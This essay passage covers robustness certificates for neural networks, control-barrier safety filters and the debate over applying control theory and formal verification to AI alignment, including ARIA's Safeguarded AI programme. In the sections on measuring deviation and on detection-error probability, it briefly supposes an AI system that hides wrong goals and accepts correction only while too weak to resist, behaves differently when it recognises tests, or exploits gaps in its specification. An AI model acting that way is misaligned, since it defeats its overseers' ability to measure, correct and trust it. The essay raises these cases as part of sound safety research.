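Transformers are hard to bound because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The function x² presents the same difficulty, since its slope grows with x and no single Lipschitz constant covers every input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of other image classifiers.

It is also unclear what counts as a small change to text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies parts of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, mainly in its 124-million-parameter version. Each number that represents a token can move by up to 0.002, about 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the perturbation set contains no other text. For results that span several layers, the paper estimates part of the approximation error by sampling and multiplies it by a safety factor, so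 those results are not complete proofs.

Zhang and colleagues' method still revealed a difference that ordinary inspection had missed between two of GPT-2's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Earlier researchers had assigned both heads the same role. For changes of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified that one head kept its main target on all 60 test prompts, but they could certify this for the other head on only one prompt.

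Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, choose a set that contains real rewordings. For each word, they take the smallest convex region around the representations of its synonyms. Verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff check one layer at a time. They find that replacing one word with a synonym changes GPT-2's next-token prediction 21 per cent of the time. In those cases, no verifier could validly certify that the prediction stays the same across the synonyms.

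The competition includes a more limited check on text. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The verifier checks a box that contains all the generated paraphrases of a sentence. The check covers the small network but not the language model, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

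Gaussian smoothing does not transfer directly to text either, because adding Gaussian noise to a word has no clear meaning. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes randomly removing parts of the prompt instead. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) considers random rewordings that keep the meaning. Robustness to these is easier to achieve than robustness to rewordings chosen by an attacker.

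Other certificates guarantee that a model's answer will stay the same if no more than a certain number of training examples are altered. In one method, developers divide the data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. One altered example can affect only one model, and at worst moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If 70 models vote for one answer and 20 for another, the lead of 50 tolerates 24 altered examples. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains why this method does not easily extend to generated text. The certificate for each token assumes that all earlier tokens stay the same, and it counts any different token as a failure, even if the new wording is harmless.

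### Safety filters

A certificate leaves the network as it is, whereas a safety filter changes what a controller does. Engineers describe the safe states with a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. They require that

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

for a chosen positive α. As h shrinks, it has to fall ever more slowly, so it never becomes negative. At each moment, the filter solves a small quadratic program to find the action closest to the one the controller proposes that also meets this condition. If the proposed action already meets it, the filter does nothing.

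This guarantee assumes that the actuators deliver exactly what the filter requests. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, ask what happens if the whole control signal, including the filter's correction, is too strong or too weak. They study filters that are optimal for some cost function, a class that includes those based on quadratic programs. Without disturbances, the tolerance depends on how the plant and the unfiltered controller behave along the safety boundary:

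| Plant without control | Unfiltered controller | Tolerated change in gain |
|---|---|---|
| safe | unsafe | down to half |
| unsafe | safe | up without limit |
| unsafe | unsafe | down to half, or up without limit |

For example, if the current carries a boat away from a nearby quay, the filter lets the controller steer towards the quay as long as the current offsets this, so extra gain could cause a collision. If the current carries the boat towards the quay, the filtered controller has to steer away, and extra gain only makes it steer away harder.

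Lyu and colleagues caution that when the gain is wrong, the system is guaranteed to return to the safe set only from nearby states, so a large disturbance could push it out permanently. They therefore propose a stronger correction that tolerates any gain of one half or more in all these cases and returns the system to the safe set from any state, but it requires more control effort.

### Safe but unstable

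A system can stay in the safe set without reaching its target. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters*, study this problem for linear plants with one linear safety constraint. They multiply the filter's correction by a factor κ and leave the original controller's action unchanged. Safety holds for every κ of at least 1, because a stronger correction pushes further in the safe direction. When κ is below 1, the barrier condition fails whenever the filter acts. The range of κ that preserves stability is different.

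Their first example behaves like a weight on a spring, with position x and velocity v. The controller tries to bring it to rest at x = 0, and the safety condition is h = 0.5x + v + 1 ≥ 0, with α = 1. Suppose the weight is at rest at x = 5:

- The controller and the spring together would accelerate it towards the target at 11.
- Since h is 3.5, the condition allows only 3.5, so the filter adds 7.5 in the opposite direction.
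- If the correction is 50 per cent too strong, it adds 11.25, and the weight accelerates away from the target at 0.25.

The weight then keeps moving away forever, and h keeps rising, so the system becomes safer by the filter's measure. If the weight starts from rest at x = 4, the same faulty filter lets it start moving back towards the target, so a test with small displacements could miss the problem.

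While the filter is active, the loop's polynomial is

s² + (0.7 + 0.8κ)s + 2.2 − 1.7κ,

which stays stable until κ reaches 2.2/1.7, or 1.29. The guarantees of safety and stability therefore hold together only for κ between 1 and 1.29. Lyu and colleagues' remedy makes the filter's correction stronger, so an engineer who adopts it should check stability as well.

The second example is an aircraft with a roll-rate limit, controlled by a linear-quadratic regulator. While the filter is inactive, the loop tolerates any positive gain and has a phase margin of about 73°. When the filter acts, the smallest phase shift that destabilises the loop is 2.9°, and a correction 1.8 per cent too strong also destabilises it. An engineer who measured only the original loop's margins would miss this loss of robustness.

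Mousavi and colleagues also show how to design the original controller to account for the filter. For the aircraft, this raises the upper limit on κ from 1.018 to 16.6. For the weight on a spring, it raises the limit from 1.29 to 6.2, but the longest delay the active loop can tolerate falls from 1.50 to 1.18 seconds.

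## The dispute over bringing control theory to alignment

Safety filters apply control theory to one controller at a time. Some researchers want to go further and make control theory a foundation of alignment research. Sceptics reply that the theory needs a measurable target and a tested model of the system, and that nobody has either for the values of a large AI model.

### The case for control theory

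In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment. Much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which makes it hard to generalise results or compare techniques rigorously. Researchers also lack a shared account of how safeguards at different levels affect one another. For example, poor training data can undermine a filter on the outputs. Perrier therefore divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from hardware through training and outputs to social institutions, and asks what people can measure and adjust in each.

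The designer of each layer would guarantee a bound on how strongly that layer responds to its inputs, and the designer of the next layer would rely on that bound. The small-gain theorem similarly uses bounds on the parts of a feedback loop to prove that the loop is stable. Perrier adds that a guarantee about outputs must cover both the model's randomness and the remaining uncertainty about its trained parameters.

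Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, are more cautious about applying control theory directly to AI. Control engineers usually start from explicit equations, whereas a neural network's behaviour is implicit in weights learned from data. In control, "stability" describes how a system moves over time, but some machine-learning researchers use it to mean that predictions stay accurate when the data change. Ullrich and colleagues propose redefining stability, robustness and sensitivity for several classes of AI system, and call this approach "data control". This would give researchers a common vocabulary, but each class would still need its own theorems.

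Another argument concerns AI systems that keep learning or help build their successors. Small errors in such a system's values could grow with each round, so its developers could not rely on getting the values exactly right at the start. Operators of a spacecraft bound for Mars face the same problem and solve it by correcting the course on the way.

Regular correction can stop a deviation from growing without limit. Suppose each round of learning multiplies a system's deviation from its target by 1.1 and then adds 1 unit. Starting from zero, the deviation reaches about 1,160 after 50 rounds. If developers measure it after every round and remove 20 per cent, the deviation levels off at about 6.7. They don't need to know the growth factor accurately, because the same correction keeps the deviation bounded for any factor below 1.25.

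Proponents of this approach accept that it requires a defined target, tests that detect every important kind of deviation, and adjustments that reliably push the system in the right direction. Developers also need to act quickly enough, although they may be able to pause an AI system between adjustments, which is impossible with a spacecraft in flight.

### LQG applied to a model's weights

Perrier illustrates the proposal with a model of training. The state w is the list of a network's weights. Each training step subtracts an update u and adds random noise ξ, and a safety score y, such as a toxicity rating, is a weighted sum of the weights plus noise v:

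w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t), and y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t).

A regulator chooses the updates, and a Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score. Perrier cites the separation principle, the theorem that lets a designer optimise the regulator and the filter separately, to show that the pair is "jointly optimal". This optimality holds for the nominal model, and Doyle's counterexample showed that it does not guarantee any stability margin. Perrier does not calculate a margin or specify a perturbation set. However, Perrier presents this design as a toy example, and elsewhere recommends H-infinity and other robust methods when the model may be wrong.

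The toy does not have Doyle's weakness if there is only one weight. Let c = 1, let the regulator remove a fraction k of the estimated weight at each step, and let the filter correct its estimate by a fraction L of the prediction error. If each update really has m times the predicted effect, the loop's polynomial is

z² − (2 − k − L)z + 1 − k − L + mkL.

In discrete time, stability requires both roots to have magnitude below 1. This holds for every m between 0 and 1/k + 1/L, an upper limit that always exceeds 2. Delay matters more. With k = L = 0.5, the loop remains stable as long as updates are less than four times as strong as predicted, but it becomes unstable if each update affects the score five steps later than modeled.

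With many weights, the filter in the example generally does not exist. Its constant gain depends on a matrix P that must satisfy

Pc cᵀP / (cᵀPc + σ²) = Σ,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the score and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training noise. The matrix on the left has rank one, so there is no solution if the noise moves the weights in two or more independent directions. A single score reveals only one combination of the weights, and the others drift without affecting it.

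Developers can avoid this problem by reading the weights directly. But they don't know c, the effect of each weight on behaviour, which in a real network also changes as the weights change. If the true c points more than 90° away from the assumed one, a controller that moves the weights along the assumed c to lower the score will raise it. A useful guarantee would therefore need a bound on the error in c, and the example gives no way to find one.

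### Guaranteed Safe AI after two years

Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, relies on proof more than on correction. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model corresponds to the nominal model in robust control, and can include a perturbation set if the modelers state how uncertain they are.

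Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

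The programme has since changed course:

- In November 2025 it cancelled a plan to train specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway.
- It later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and rapid progress had falsified this.
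- The programme's thesis of May 2026, by its new director, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. It also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

ARIA's programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects and is due to end in late 2027. Its original claim about advanced AI in the physical world remains largely untested. ARIA says it moved to cybersecurity because of the speed of AI progress and the politics, not because an attempt at modelling failed. But software is also where formal verification has the best record, because code is already an exact mathematical object. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

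### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. Eliminating every software failure would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

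Biology is much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro, who also advocate provable safety, had suggested machines that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The modeller would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

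A reader of Dickson's article objected that Dickson criticises a stronger proposal than the one actually made. One suggestion was a machine that cannot synthesise certain specified pathogens, which requires no simulation of the human body. This guarantee is narrower, since it does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

Dickson's remaining practical objection applies even to narrow guarantees. Customers have to know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot check this. Ammann also treats this verification as an open problem and hopes to adapt methods from cryptography and supply-chain security.

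The two sides also disagree about how much AI can help. Dickson expected AI to speed up proofs but did not expect it to transform modelling before superintelligence. Since then, AI has made software much cheaper to produce. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But Ammann observes that as proofs become easier, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. This supports Dickson's view that modelling is the hard part, but not necessarily his view that it will remain so until superintelligence.

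Dickson would accept formal models that give rough estimates of tolerances or failure rates, and objects mainly to calling the results guarantees. Control engineers already take a position between the two sides. They prove results for a stated set of errors and test whether the real errors belong to that set.

### Who measures the deviation?

Critics of the feedback argument say that it assumes the hardest parts of alignment are already solved. Nobody has agreed on a precise target for an AI system's values, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how far a system is from such a target. If developers could measure that distance reliably, they could train the weights to reduce it and would have little need for control theory.

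Feedback corrects errors in the system but not in the measurement. Suppose the tests in the earlier calculation always report a deviation 3 units lower than the true one. The correction is then too small every round, and the true deviation levels off at about 11.7 instead of 6.7. Removing the whole measured deviation each round still leaves an error of 3. A fixed measurement error does not make this loop unstable, but no amount of correction can make the loop more accurate than its measurements.

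A second objection is that deviation may not grow gradually. An AI system could have the wrong goals from the start and accept correction only while it is too weak to resist. Its measured deviation might then stay small until its abilities passed some threshold. A linear model of small errors, which suits a spacecraft close to its planned course, would not predict this change.

Control theory can show which quantities matter in this dispute, but it can't supply the measurements. Existing tests detect some kinds of misbehaviour, so feedback is useful for those. But the over-optimisation of reward models showed that a measurement good enough to guide some improvement may not be good enough to guide unlimited improvement.

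Sceptics also point out that two models of behaviour have no natural distance between them. The gap metric partly solves this for feedback loops, and the STARC distance does so for reward functions, but both require knowledge of the system or its environment. KL divergence is convenient for open-ended conversation, but a policy with a tiny divergence from a safe one can still produce rare, disastrous answers.

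### How large a set should be

Researchers who have agreed on a nominal model and a distance still have to decide how large a perturbation set to guard against. Control engineers test a proposed set using model validation, which Roy Smith and John Doyle adapted to robust control in 1992. An engineer records a plant's inputs and outputs, then checks whether any error in the set, together with noise of an allowed size, could have produced the record. If not, the set is too small.

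Suppose the nominal model predicts an output of 10, the measured output is 11.5, and the noise is at most 0.5. The model must be wrong by at least 10 per cent. If the noise could be as large as 1.5, the same measurement would be consistent with a perfect model. The data alone don't determine how much of a discrepancy comes from noise and how much from model error. The same ambiguity arises when a reward model disagrees with human raters who also disagree with one another.

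Data can show that a set is too small, but cannot prove that it is large enough, even if it passes the test. For the plant that destabilised the adaptive controllers of the 1970s, a test with a slow wave, at one radian per second, would reveal a relative error of 13 per cent. The error was 113 per cent at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency that caused the failure. An AI developer who tests only ordinary prompts may underestimate the error in the same way.

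The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent study decision makers who distrust their own models of the economy. In *Robust Estimation and Control Under Commitment*, the decision maker considers alternatives whose relative entropy (KL divergence) with respect to the preferred model is limited. The aim is to guard against errors that would be statistically hard to detect. There is less reason to include an alternative that the data would almost certainly have exposed already.

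A detection-error probability makes this precise, and Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, connect it with robust control. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Choose a size for the set and find the worst model in it.
2. Simulate many data sets, as long as the real one, from the preferred model. Count how often a likelihood test wrongly favours the worst model.
3. Do the reverse with data from the worst model.
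4. Average the two error rates.

A result of 50 per cent means the data can't distinguish the models, and a result near zero means the data almost always can. The economist adjusts the size of the set until the probability reaches a chosen value, such as 10 per cent.

Two simple cases have exact answers. In the first, the worst model shifts the average of some normally distributed measurement. With T independent observations, the detection-error probability is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds h√T/2, where h is the shift in standard deviations. In the second, the preferred model says that an AI system never fails, and the alternative says that it fails with probability q on each use. The only possible mistake is to see no failures when the alternative is true, so the average error is half of (1 − q)ᵀ. For a detection-error probability of 10 per cent, the limits are:

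| Observations | Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Failure rate | Failures per day in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.18 | 0.8% | 80,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.016% | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0026 | 0.00016% | 16 |

A widely used system could still fail every day after passing a million tests. The method also assumes that real use resembles the tests. An AI system that recognises tests and behaves differently in them could pass any number, so the data would never rule out this behaviour. Economists have considered comparable errors. Hansen and Sargent's *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* describes two equilibria, one of which allows for misspecification that cannot be detected even with infinite data.

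The choice of 10 per cent is also a matter of judgement. A macroeconomist may reasonably ignore an alternative that the data make unlikely, but an alignment researcher might still worry about it if it led to catastrophe. Hansen and Sargent's more recent *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* separates uncertainty about which model to believe from the concern that the models are misspecified. Adding candidate models of an AI system's behaviour addresses the first problem but may leave the second unresolved.

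Ammann proposes a further check that would compare new observations with the mathematical model of the environment while a system is running and report safety-relevant anomalies. This could expose an error that earlier tests missed, as long as the error shows up in the observations before it does serious damage.

### Errors that an optimiser can find

A worst-case guarantee covers every error in the perturbation set, even one chosen by an intelligent opponent, but an AI system may find an error that the designers left out of the set. Perrier lists this among the objections to control theory, in the form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier replies that the problem affects every method based on optimisation, and that minimax and game-theoretic methods can account for attempts to exploit a specification.

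The reply is right about the exploits that designers include, but a minimax calculation needs a list or a mathematical description of the opponent's possible moves, and it does not protect against moves outside that description. Perrier also answers the objection that large models are too complex by saying that approximate models can still give useful bounds. This is true only if someone can bound the approximation error, including in situations that the AI system seeks out.

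Control engineers met a mild form of this problem in computer-optimised loops that had good gain and phase margins but little tolerance for errors in both at once. They can add such combined errors to the requirements and redesign the controller. Alignment researchers can do the same with exploits they find in tests, but the method depends on finding each exploit before it causes irreversible harm.
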